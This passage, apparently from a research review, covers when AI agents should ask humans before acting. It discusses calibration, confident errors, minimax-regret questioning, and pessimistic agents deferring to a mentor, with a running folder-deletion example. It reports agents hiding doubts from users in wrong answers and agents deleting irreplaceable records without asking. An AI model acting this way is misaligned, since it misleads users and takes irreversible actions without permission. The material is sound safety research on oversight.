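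Llama's initial forecasts of final success in the household tasks were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293, so runs heading for failure tended to get the higher estimates. Recalibration gave nearly every run the same probability, about 11 per cent, which brought the calibration error below 0.001 and the AUROC to 0.498, close to chance. Lin and colleagues point out that, judged on calibration alone, this forecast would have ranked best of the four they compared.

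The evidence on first errors comes from two small models and one simulated benchmark, and the agents could not ask. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was tested only in the question-answering experiment. It answered 72 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the Qwen model, but its calibration error was twice as large and it was overconfident at every step.

### Whether more accurate agents admit doubt

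Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between accuracy and willingness to admit doubt in *Accurate but Not Humble*. They gave agents tasks in which the evidence conflicted with the model's existing beliefs or two sources disagreed. For the harder tasks, they selected questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly when working without tools. They tested five combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands with GPT-5, on four sets of tasks.

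Sun and colleagues' main measure is the share of tasks an agent got wrong in which its final answer acknowledged any remaining uncertainty, as judged by another language model. They call this escalation, although the agent only has to mention a doubt in its answer and doesn't have to stop and ask. Across the combinations of agent and task set, the fitted escalation rate fell from about 38 per cent where accuracy was lowest to under 10 per cent where it was highest.

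The agents had often come across the conflict. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, Claude Code scored 90 per cent on a measure of whether it recognised a conflict while working, yet its wrong final answers often didn't mention the conflict. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the right answer tended to appear first in the opening tenth of the steps.

Sun and colleagues suggest that benchmarks and training may be responsible, because they sometimes reward a guess but don't reward an admission of doubt. Selection could also produce the pattern. As an agent improves, it corrects the errors that are easiest to notice, so a growing share of the remaining errors look right to it. The better agent would then be no less willing to admit doubt, but it would have fewer doubts about the errors it still makes. The data can't distinguish these explanations because they cover so few agents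 and each model is tied to its own software. Under either explanation, a designer who upgrades to a more accurate model can expect fewer errors but should not expect the agent to flag those that remain.

Sun and colleagues gave agents a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that take many steps to answer, GPT-5 then expressed doubt in 60.7 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 1.6 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. The models can evidently express doubt when told to. But the measure leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the instruction made them express doubt about wrong answers in particular or about all answers. Since a short instruction can change behaviour this much, it is also a good idea to record confidence and asking in separate runs.

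### Errors made with certainty

A designer who distrusts an agent's stated confidence might use signals that are harder to distort, such as the probability the model assigns to its own words or whether it repeats an answer when asked again. Two 2025 studies tested these signals on factual questions, and each singled out the errors that should be hardest to catch.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases in which a model knows the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. They identified these cases in three stages:

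1. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness.
2. They put the question in a different setting, for example after a few lines in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
3. They measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer and compared it with a threshold.

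They chose the certainty threshold that best separated equal-sized samples of right and wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were above it. This held for three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, the gap between that probability and the next most likely option's, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers all mean the same thing. Further training to follow instructions made the problem worse. In one setting, the most certain fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had probabilities of at least 0.5, and this rose to at least 0.9 after instruction training.

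These errors are partly systematic. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors a model made in the child's setting with those it made in a setting about two students. The two sets overlapped far more than they would if drawn at random from the model's errors. For Mistral on one question set, the overlap was 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent by chance. The researchers also tried three methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain. All three left a considerable share of the wrong answers in place, and the one that relied on repeated sampling did worst.

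Simhi and colleagues studied confident errors only on questions the models could answer correctly. They deliberately excluded cases in which a model is confidently wrong because it never learned the right answer, so the study doesn't cover unknown unknowns. The errors they studied may be easier to expose, since the model answers correctly when the question comes without the extra lines. A tester could put the same case to an agent in several wordings and check whether the answer changes, but this would miss errors that the agent repeats in every wording.

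Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did include such beliefs in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared a model's most likely answer to a question with 15 answers sampled with some randomness. If the most likely answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched it in meaning, they classed it as a self-consistent error. As models in two families grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to around 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors can't be detected by sampling repeatedly.

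Tan and colleagues then compared how well several detectors distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The ranges in the table cover four models and two sets of questions. Each figure is an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
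| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the detectors that need no training when wrong answers varied between samples, and the worst when they didn't. It rates an answer as more reliable when samples agree, so a wrong answer that appears in every sample gets the best possible rating. An agent that asked a person only when its samples disagreed would never ask about these errors.

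The probe is a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations as it answers. For the figures in the table, Tan and colleagues trained it on one of two question sets and tested it on the other. It detected self-consistent errors better than the other methods did, but not as well as it detected errors that varied. This suggests that the activations contain only weak evidence of self-consistent errors.

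The second model recovered part of the loss. Tan and colleagues gave it the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on its internal states, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the score on self-consistent errors by between 0.05 and 0.10. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83, still below the 0.91 that the original probe reached on errors that varied. The method works because different models often make different self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

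That rate may not carry over from trivia and science questions to forecasts about an agent's own work. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before starting each task, whether they would succeed. All three agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. The probes also learned from self-consistent errors that people had already identified using known answers. A designer who wants to train such a detector for folders first has to find cases where the agent was sure it could delete a folder that was the only copy.

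## Choosing questions by the regret they could prevent

A confident error can keep an agent from asking questions. One way to prevent this is to leave probabilities out of the decision to ask. The agent still lists the states it considers possible but gives them no weights. It asks a question when acting without the answer could turn out much worse than asking. This rule, called minimax regret, goes back to Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*.

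### The rule in the deletion example

Regret is the payoff of the best action in a given state minus the payoff of the action taken:

regret(a, s) = maxₐ′ u(a′, s) − u(a, s)

The agent finds each option's largest regret over the listed states and picks the option with the smallest one. Asking is one of the options. If the owner's answer is complete and true, the agent then takes the best action, so its regret in every state is just what it loses by asking.

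| | Copy | In use | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Archive | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ask, at a cost of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent asks, although the calculated value of asking is only 0.096. Its 99.9 per cent confidence that the folder is a copy doesn't affect the decision. In this example, it asks whenever the penalty for asking is less than 4, the regret it risks by archiving. If the penalty is 5, asking has a regret of 5, so the agent archives instead.

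An agent that follows this rule asks about every folder, including those that hold the only copy of some records, even though it never listed that possibility. It asks because it did list the possibility that a folder is in use, and the owner's reply can reveal the danger it missed. Whether this saves the records depends on how the agent handles a reply that fits nothing on its list. But if "copy" is the only state the agent lists, deleting has no regret in any listed state, so it never asks.

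Doubts about the owner also have a different effect under this rule. Suppose, as before, that the owner is right nine times in ten. If a service uses the folder, an agent that follows the owner's answers gets 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 90 − 1 = −4.6 on average, a regret of 10.6. Archiving has a regret of at most 4, so the agent archives without asking. The agent that calculated the value of asking also chose not to ask this owner, but it deleted the folder.

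An agent using the worst-case rule, which compares payoffs instead of regrets, would never ask here, because archiving always yields 6 and asking can yield as little as 5. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, point out that regret, unlike the worst-case payoff, indicates how much the decision could improve with more information.

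### Asking about unknown rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, applies minimax regret to agents that act many times and can ask many questions. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which the agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The agent in the paper knows how its actions change the world but not how much the user values the results. For each state s and action a, it knows only a range for the reward r(s, a). The feasible set R contains every reward function consistent with what the user has said so far.

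Write V(f, r) for the value of policy f when the reward function is r. The largest regret of f is

MR(f, R) = max [V(g, r) − V(f, r)], over every reward function r in R and every policy g

This amounts to a game in which an adversary picks the reward function and the rival policy that make f look worst. The agent then works in a loop:

1. Find the policy whose largest regret is smallest, along with the adversary's reply to it.
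2. If that regret is below a set tolerance, stop and follow the policy.
3. Otherwise pick a reward r(s, a) and a number b, and ask the user whether r(s, a) is at least b.
4. Remove from R every reward function that the answer rules out, and start again.

Regan and Boutilier tried two strategies for picking the reward in step 3. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest range. "Current solution" multiplies each range by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's policy would collect that reward, and picks the reward with the largest product, so it avoids questions about rewards that neither policy would collect. Both strategies put b at the midpoint of the range, so either answer halves it.

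In a test with 50 unknown rewards, the agent reached a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and zero regret in fewer than 100. In a larger test on managing a computer system, with 900 unknown rewards, the agent asked questions about roughly 12 per cent of them. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier report that minimax regret was much more effective at choosing questions than the worst-case rule.

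However, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that this approach limits the regret that remains after the questions, but not how many questions it takes to reach a given tolerance.

How much an agent learns depends on which question it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping agent that may recommend a product only if the product's largest possible regret, given the customer's answer, is at most 0.05. After a neutral question, the agent could certify a recommendation in 34 of 40 cases. After a question targeted in a sponsor's interest, it could do so in only 16. In the other 24, the answer was too uninformative to meet the limit, so the agent had to ask a neutral question as well. This check assumes that customers answer honestly and that the formula for their preferences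 is exactly right.

The computation can also be slow. Finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Regan and Boutilier shorten the work by first listing the policies that are best for at least one feasible reward function, since the adversary never needs any other. The length of that list depends mainly on how many separate quantities make up the reward. With two quantities, the average list grew only from about 3 policies to 11 when the number of states rose from 4 to 64. With eight quantities and 64 states, the average was 6,116 policies, and the search took about 22 hours. An incomplete list is often good enough. In the later paper, 500 policies brought the error well below 1 per cent of its starting value.

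The deletion agent could use this method even if nobody had thought of sole copies. Suppose the designer tells it only that deleting a folder is worth between −2,000 and 10. The largest possible regret is then 2,006 for deleting and 4 for archiving. If the agent's tolerance is 4 or more, it archives without asking. If its tolerance is 1, it needs to ask whether deleting is worth at least 6, and it can act on the reply whatever the owner's reason is. The range includes the loss of the records because it limits how bad the result can be without specifying the cause.

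The choice of b greatly affects how many questions the agent needs. If it started at the midpoint, it would ask whether deleting is worth at least −995, and it would need nine such questions before it could delete an ordinary copy. With b = 6, one question is enough to decide whether to delete.

Regan and Boutilier's guarantee covers only rewards inside the feasible set. In this example, a range that is too narrow can still work. With a range from −90 to 10, the agent asks whether deleting is worth at least 6, the owner of a sole copy says no, and the agent archives. But with a range from 8 to 10, it deletes every folder without asking.

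### Permission to change things

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use regret only to decide what to ask about, and rely on a separate rule for safety. Their agent has a list of features of its surroundings, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. It knows that it may change some of them and must not change others. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, so it leaves them alone until the user says it may.

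In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Two slower routes involve moving a box and opening a door, and the slowest of the four requires only opening the door. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind any of this. To find out what is worth asking, it runs an algorithm called DomPolicies:

1. Plan as if the user allowed every unknown change, and note which features the best plan would alter. Here that is the carpet.
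2. Forbid some combination of the features noted so far, plan again, and add any new features that the new plan would alter.
3. Stop after checking every combination of the noted features.

The algorithm finds four relevant features: the carpet, two boxes and one door. It leaves out a third box and another door because no best plan would touch them, whatever the user allowed. It also skips combinations whose best plan it has already found, which in this example are 11 of the 16.

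The robot may then ask one question about at most k features. For each possible question, it works out the most value it could lose, under any set of permissions, by asking that question instead of another of the same size. It picks the question for which this maximum loss is smallest. Suppose the robot already has a safe route worth 2, the carpet route is worth 10, the slow route through the door is worth 5, and it may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door, a loss of 5 − 2 = 3. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet, a loss of 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot asks about the carpet.

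Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places, over 1,500 trials. Their algorithm for choosing the question, MMRQ-k, always matched an exhaustive search and took less time. They also compared it with a greedy heuristic that builds the question by repeatedly adding the features of whichever plan would currently cause the most regret. The heuristic often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, and almost any question did well when it could ask about nearly all ten. MMRQ-k had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

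Choosing a poor question slows this robot down but doesn't make it less safe, because the robot still changes nothing without permission. That makes the design attractive for the deletion agent. If the existence of each folder is a feature, the agent may not delete any folder until the owner agrees, even if it cannot tell why the owner might object. The designer has to foresee what the agent might alter, but not every reason why that might matter. The protection covers only the listed features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of how its actions change the world, so a robot whose model leaves out the cat will let it escape.

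Their original method assumes that the agent already knows one safe way to do the task. For agents that don't, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, bring probabilities back. In a small example, one route changes features 1 and 2 and another changes features 1 and 3. The user allows feature 1 with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking first about the features most likely to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average. It is better to start with feature 1, because both routes depend on it and a refusal ends the search at once:

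0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions

The agent uses these probabilities only to order its questions. If they are wrong, it asks more questions than necessary, but it still doesn't act without permission.

### Pricing a better model

An agent may suspect that its model is wrong without knowing where. In *Rational Misspecification*, Eilat and Eliaz (2025) ask how much such an agent should be willing to pay for a better model. The agent can't calculate an expected gain because it has no sound probabilities for what it might learn, so they calculate the most it could regret not learning.

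A model here gives the probability of each consequence y for each action a. Let a₀ be the action that the agent plans to take under its current model. If a different model g is true, the agent's regret from ignoring it is

R(g) = maxₐ E[u(a, y) | g] − E[u(a₀, y) | g]

with both expectations taken under g. The agent's current model is wrong, but some of the information in it is correct. Let G be the set of all models consistent with that information. The upper bound on what the agent would pay is

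R* = the largest value of R(g) for any g in G

If a better model costs more than R*, the agent won't buy it, however it weighs the possible models. Eilat and Eliaz call such an agent "rationally misspecified". If the price is below R*, the agent may or may not buy the model.

One of Eilat and Eliaz's cases, adapted from the economist Ran Spiegler, concerns a dietary supplement. Good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.3, though they allow a range of costs. Half the population is healthy, and the supplement doesn't change who is. It does affect the level of a chemical in the blood, which is abnormal only in people who are unwell and don't take the supplement. People see that a normal level goes with good health and wrongly conclude that the supplement improves health by correcting the level. Their choices affect the statistics they learn from, and behavior settles when two-thirds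 of people take the supplement, because taking it and not taking it then look equally good.

People who take the supplement would regret their choice most if it did nothing. Given what they know, their regret can't exceed the supplement's cost, 0.3, because half of non-takers have an abnormal level and everybody with an abnormal level is unwell. This bound equals what they would actually save by knowing the truth. Non-takers would regret their choice most if every healthy person were a taker, which is consistent with the known facts if three-quarters of takers and no non-takers are healthy. Non-takers would then gain 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 by switching.

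At a price of 0.4, only people who already make the right choice could be willing to pay for the truth, and the truth would only confirm their choice. Eilat and Eliaz find the same ordering whenever the supplement costs between 0.25 and 0.375. So the largest possible regret is a poor way to judge who needs the answer.

The bound can also be zero. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option that always pays 2 and a risky one that pays 3 or 1. It has tried each once, judges them by their average payoff so far, and can pay to try each again. Whether the risky option paid 3 or 1 the first time, getting the other result the second time would only bring its average to 2, the same as the safe option, so the agent would have no reason to switch. Since a second trial can't improve its choice, the agent won't pay for one. In the class of two-player games that Eilat and Eliaz study, this happens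 after every possible first result exactly when one action is safe and the other's payoffs average out to the same amount.

These calculations assume that the agent considers only one further trial at a time. Two more trials could change its mind, because results of 3, 1 and 1 average 1.67, which is less than the 2 the safe option pays. If the risky option pays 1 nine times in ten, an agent that saw a 3 first will keep choosing it and lose 0.8 per choice on average. An agent that evaluates its questions one at a time can therefore reject a series of questions that would be worth asking together.

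The deletion agent's bound depends on which consequences it lists. Suppose it trusts its log, which shows one outage per thousand deletions, and lists only two consequences, a harmless deletion and an outage. Only one model fits the log, deleting is the best action under that model, and R* is zero. If the agent also lists the loss of irreplaceable records, which the log wouldn't show, the models consistent with the log include one in which every deletion without an outage destroys such records, and R* rises to about 1,005. With the true frequencies, learning the right model would lead the agent to archive by default and gain 16.3 per folder, so the first bound is far too low and the second is about sixty times too high.

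### Likelihood, extra options and missing states

Critics of minimax regret object that it ignores how likely each state is, so the deletion agent would ask about every folder even if a service used only one in a billion. Weighting each regret by its probability, as *Act or Clarify?* (2026) does in its model of when people ask for clarification, answers this objection but brings back the original fault. This is because the expected regret of the action that looks best always equals the value of perfect information. For the deletion agent, the expected regret of deleting is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 96 = 0.096, which is exactly the calculated value of asking. Removing very unlikely states from the list doesn't avoid the problem either, because it has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero.

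Ignoring likelihood does less harm when the agent is going to ask anyway and only has to decide what to ask about. Zhang and colleagues also measured expected regret when users allowed each change with some probability. MMRQ-k did better than the greedy heuristic when that probability was intermediate, even though it ignored the probabilities. The greedy heuristic did as well as MMRQ-k when users almost always agreed. When they almost always refused, asking rarely helped and the choice of method mattered little.

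A second difficulty is that an option can change what the agent does even if the agent would never choose it. Suppose the deletion agent can also move a folder to a fast server. The move is worth 10 if a service uses the folder and −20 if it doesn't, and the server's free space will be gone by the time the owner replies to a question.

| | Copy | In use | Largest regret without the fast server | Largest regret with it |
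|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −90 | 96 | 100 |
| Archive | +6 | +6 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, at a cost of 1 | +9 | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Move to the fast server | −20 | +10 | – | 30 |

The agent asks when there is no fast server. Adding one makes it archive instead, even though it never moves a folder there, because if the folder is in use, waiting for an answer now means missing a payoff of 10. An agent that maximizes expected utility wouldn't switch like this, since a new option doesn't change how it ranks the old ones. A designer who gives a minimax-regret agent a new tool should therefore recheck when it asks. Limits on regret that the agent has already established may also no longer hold. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that such a limit for one set of available policies does not generally carry over to another.

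The most serious limitation for unknown unknowns is that the agent can calculate regret only for the states, reward ranges, features or consequences on its list. When a folder holds the sole copies of some records, the deletion agent asks before deleting it only because its list includes the possibility that a service is using the folder. If a monitoring tool rules that out, "copy" is the only state left. The agent then calculates that deleting can cause no regret, and it destroys the records without asking.

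## Planning for the worst plausible model and deferring to a mentor

Minimax regret makes the deletion agent ask about every folder, while the worst-case rule (maximin) makes it ask about none. Under maximin, the agent finds each option's lowest payoff across the listed states, then picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest. Archiving guarantees 6 and asking only 5, so the agent archives.

Under this rule, a complete and true answer is worth

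minₛ maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ minₛ u(a, s)

The left-hand term is the payoff in the least favourable state when the agent knows which state it is in. The right-hand term is the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee without that knowledge. In the deletion example both are 6, so an answer is worth nothing and the agent won't give up any payoff to get one.

The result changes if the agent cannot archive the folder and can only delete it or move it to the fast server. Moving it is worth 10 if a service uses the folder and −20 if the folder is a copy, and the owner replies in time for either action. The agent can guarantee only −20 without an answer but 10 with one, so the answer is worth 30. A worst-case agent therefore asks when every action might go badly wrong, but not when it has a safe fallback.

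The fallback has a drawback. The table gives total payoffs for a thousand folders, first if the agent's probabilities are right and then if 20 of the folders hold the only copy of some records.

| | Agent's probabilities are right | 20 folders are sole copies |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 9,900 | −10,300 |
| Ask about everything | 8,996 | 8,916 |
| Archive everything | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Archiving protects the only copies without bothering the owner, but it is worth about a third less than asking. Like minimax regret, it protects them only if the agent has listed some state in which deleting does harm.

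### When an answer makes the decision worse

An agent may know only that the probability of each state lies in some range, which decision theorists call ambiguity. A common form of the worst-case rule values each option by its lowest expected payoff over that range. Good's theorem no longer applies to an agent that uses this rule, and even a free answer can leave it worse off.

Suppose an agent knows that half the folders on a server are copies. Compressing a folder is worth 10 if it is a copy and 0 if a service uses it, while leaving it alone is worth 4. Compressing has an expected payoff of 5, so the agent compresses. Now suppose the agent first sees a red or green tag on the folder. One colour marks copies and the other marks folders in use, but the agent has no idea which is which. If the tag is green, the probability that the folder is a copy equals the probability that green means "copy",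 which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same reasoning applies if the tag is red. Seeing either colour therefore widens the agent's probability from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. The lowest expected payoff of compressing drops to 0, so the agent leaves the folder alone and gets 4 instead of an expected 5.

In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe this effect, in which every possible answer widens the range, and note that it conflicts with Good's theorem. In a 1993 paper, they had worked out which sets of probabilities are prone to it.

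Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that dilation occurs only when the agent can't rule out a connection between the answer and what it cares about. If the agent knew that the tags were random, its probability would stay at one half. On this view, the wide range correctly describes an agent that doesn't know what green means. The reply is fair as an account of the agent's knowledge, but the agent still loses 1. It could avoid the loss by asking what the colours mean, or by choosing a plan before it sees the tag and keeping to it.

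Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, shows how such an agent comes to dislike information in advance. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are green or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet pays 1 if the ball drawn is green or yellow. The chance of winning is exactly two-thirds, so the agent values the bet at two-thirds. Then it learns that, before the result, somebody will tell it whether the ball is yellow. It works backwards:

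1. If it hears "not yellow", there may be no green balls in the urn, so the bet is worth 0 in the worst case.
2. There may be no yellow balls in the urn, so in the worst case it is certain to hear "not yellow".
3. The bet is therefore worth 0.

The two worst cases can't both be true, since 60 of the balls have to be green or yellow. The agent can still use both because it recalculates the worst case at each stage. If it calculated a single worst case for the whole sequence, the bet would keep its value of two-thirds.

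Li proves that an agent that reasons in stages like this never prefers partial information to no information about a bet it can't change after hearing the news. A deletion agent can change its action after hearing an answer, so a helpful answer may still outweigh the aversion to partial information. Not all cautious agents have this aversion, since those with multiplier preferences, a popular family, are indifferent to partial information.

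People sometimes behave this way too. In *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops found that information can have negative value when it makes hedging against ambiguity impossible, as "not yellow" does by separating green from yellow. The value people put on information also correlated with their aversion to ambiguity, though Eilat and Eliaz describe the experimental evidence on this link as mixed.

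### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

An agent that plans for the worst conceivable model will expect every action to end in disaster. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit the worst case to models the agent finds plausible. They also give the agent a mentor, a human or trusted policy that chooses the action whenever the agent defers.

The agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Its hypothesis space is a list of world-models, which may be infinite. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history, so the theory covers worlds in which no situation ever repeats. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

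1. Update the weights of the world-models by conditionalization and rank the models by weight.
2. Take models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β.
3. For each policy, find its value in whichever of these models it does worst. Choose the policy for which this value is highest, and call the value Y.
4. Draw one world-model at random according to the weights. Draw a model of the mentor in the same way, from a second list weighted by the mentor's past choices. Let X be the value of following that mentor in that world.
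5. Draw a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise follow the policy from step 3.

The more the mentor might achieve beyond the agent's own cautious plan, the more likely the agent is to defer. If Y is 0, no plan is sure to earn anything in every plausible model, so the agent always defers.

In the deletion example, we can treat each folder as a separate world, with probability 0.999 that it is a copy and 0.001 that it is in use. The mentor is the owner, and the agent already knows that the owner deletes copies and archives everything else.

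| | β = 0.95 | β = 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| Models the agent plans for | Copy | Copy, in use |
| Worst payoff from deleting | 10 | −90 |
| Worst payoff from archiving | 6 | 6 |
| Action if it doesn't defer | Delete | Archive |
| Chance of deferring | 0 | About 2% |

At β = 0.95, "copy" alone exceeds the required share, so the agent ignores the other state and expects the full 10 from deleting. Since the owner can't do better than that, the agent never defers. An agent described as 95 per cent pessimistic makes the same mistake as one that maximizes expected utility. At β = 0.9995, the agent has to include "in use", so it archives. It defers occasionally because the owner would probably get 10 where it gets 6. That gap is 0.04 on a scale where the distance from −90 to 10 equals 1. If Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, it falls below 0.04 in 2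 per cent of draws.

In the full theory, a world-model describes a whole run of folders, and the agent averages over chance within each model. If its only model has one folder in a thousand in use, deleting is worth 9.90 and the agent deletes at any β. Pessimism has an effect only when models disagree. The earlier agent assigned a probability of 70 per cent to a rate of one in a thousand and 30 per cent to one in twenty. With β at 0.95 it must plan for both rates, and it archives because deleting is worth only 5 at the higher one. After the log that favoured the lower rate by 565 to 1, the lower rate has a weight of 0.998. The agent with β at 0.95 now drops the higher rate and deletes, while an agent with β at 0.9995 keeps it and archives. Since the true rate was 12 in a thousand, deleting was worth 8.8 on average, and the second agent loses 2.8 per folder by archiving.

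### What the agent is guaranteed to do

Cohen and Hutter prove three results, all of which assume that the true world is on the agent's list and the mentor's true policy is on the second list. The first is that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. It can be higher. For example, if a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

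The second result is that the probability of deferring approaches zero. This follows from the first, because the agent defers only when doing so offers a clear improvement on its own plan, and the room for improvement disappears. The theorem gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to predict how many times the agent will defer in its first thousand decisions.

The third result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be something that has never happened, such as the destruction of an irreplaceable record. For a β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E. Either the mentor causes it or it doesn't happen. The proof relies on a pessimistic twin of the true world:

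1. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, and from then on all rewards are zero.
2. While E has not happened, the two make identical predictions, so the evidence never changes the ratio of their weights.
3. The weight of the true world rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, is at most one in a hundred. The twin's weight is therefore also unlikely to fall far.
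4. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent plans for. Causing E has a value of zero in the twin, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

Write w for the twin's weight at the start. The probability that the agent never causes E first is then at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

Suppose w is 0.001. With β at 0.95, the formula gives −49, which guarantees nothing. With β at 0.9995, it gives 0.5, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world gains weight before the agent takes over.

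Cohen and Hutter's guarantee requires less of the mentor than many forms of supervision do. The mentor only has to avoid making a dangerous deletion, while an owner who watches an agent and intervenes has to recognise one in time to stop it.

### Whose unknown unknowns?

The title of Cohen and Hutter's paper uses "unknown unknowns" to mean failures that the designers can't name or describe. The designers don't have to specify E or recognise it when it happens, but the agent's list has to include both the true world and a world in which E leads to zero reward. In the terms used for the deletion example, the agent gives these possibilities a small weight, so they aren't unknown unknowns.

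The difference matters for the sole copies. Suppose a monitoring tool has ruled out "in use", and the agent gives 0.9999 to "copy" and 0.0001 to "only copy". With β at 0.9995, the agent plans only for "copy" and deletes. It would archive if β were at least 0.9999. So a designer who sets β is guessing how small a weight the agent might give to the truth. If that weight is zero, no value of β will make the agent plan for the truth, and step 3 of the proof fails because the true world has no weight to keep.

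Cohen and Hutter's solution is to use a very large list of world-models, such as every one that a computer can approximate in a certain sense. They consider it innocuous to assume that such a list contains the truth, but nobody can run an agent that uses it. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple, and they hope that approximations will preserve the results in practice. A smaller list also gives less protection, because it covers only events that a program can detect within the list's time and memory limits.

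### How much pessimism is too much?

Earlier researchers had tried a more extreme form of pessimism. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learning method that maximizes the worst possible return, and others extended it to worlds the agent doesn't know in advance. According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that this pessimism does more harm than good. Gaskett tested a milder version, which assumes that at each future step the agent has some chance of taking the worst action instead of the best.

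Cohen and Hutter's agent is milder in a different way, because it averages over chance within each model and ignores the least likely models. Gaskett's finding therefore doesn't apply to it directly, but it gives reason to doubt that a designer can raise β towards 1 without losing performance. The theory guarantees only that the agent eventually matches its mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue informally, without experimental evidence, that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would still do better than a human, because people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain.

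The guarantee against unprecedented events also covers good ones. An agent that has never merged two duplicate archives may avoid merging them for the same reason it avoids destroying a record. It then has to wait for the mentor to merge duplicates first.

### Later versions

Cohen and Hutter's bound on unprecedented events covers the agent's whole lifetime, but their results on performance and deferral hold only in the limit. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) presents the first finite error bounds for an agent in equally general worlds. Its agent copies the mentor instead of pursuing rewards, which is an easier problem, and asks for help when it is uncertain what the mentor would do.

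*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposed using that imitator to restrain an agent that does pursue rewards. Developers of language models commonly penalize an agent for departing from a base model that predicts human behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a good Bayesian predictor can't rule out actions that the human would never take, so it gives them some probability, and the agent can take them with little penalty. An imitator that asks for help in such situations would, in theory, prevent this. Cohen and colleagues found evidence of the problem when they trained a language model, but they could not test their solution because the imitator is also intractable.

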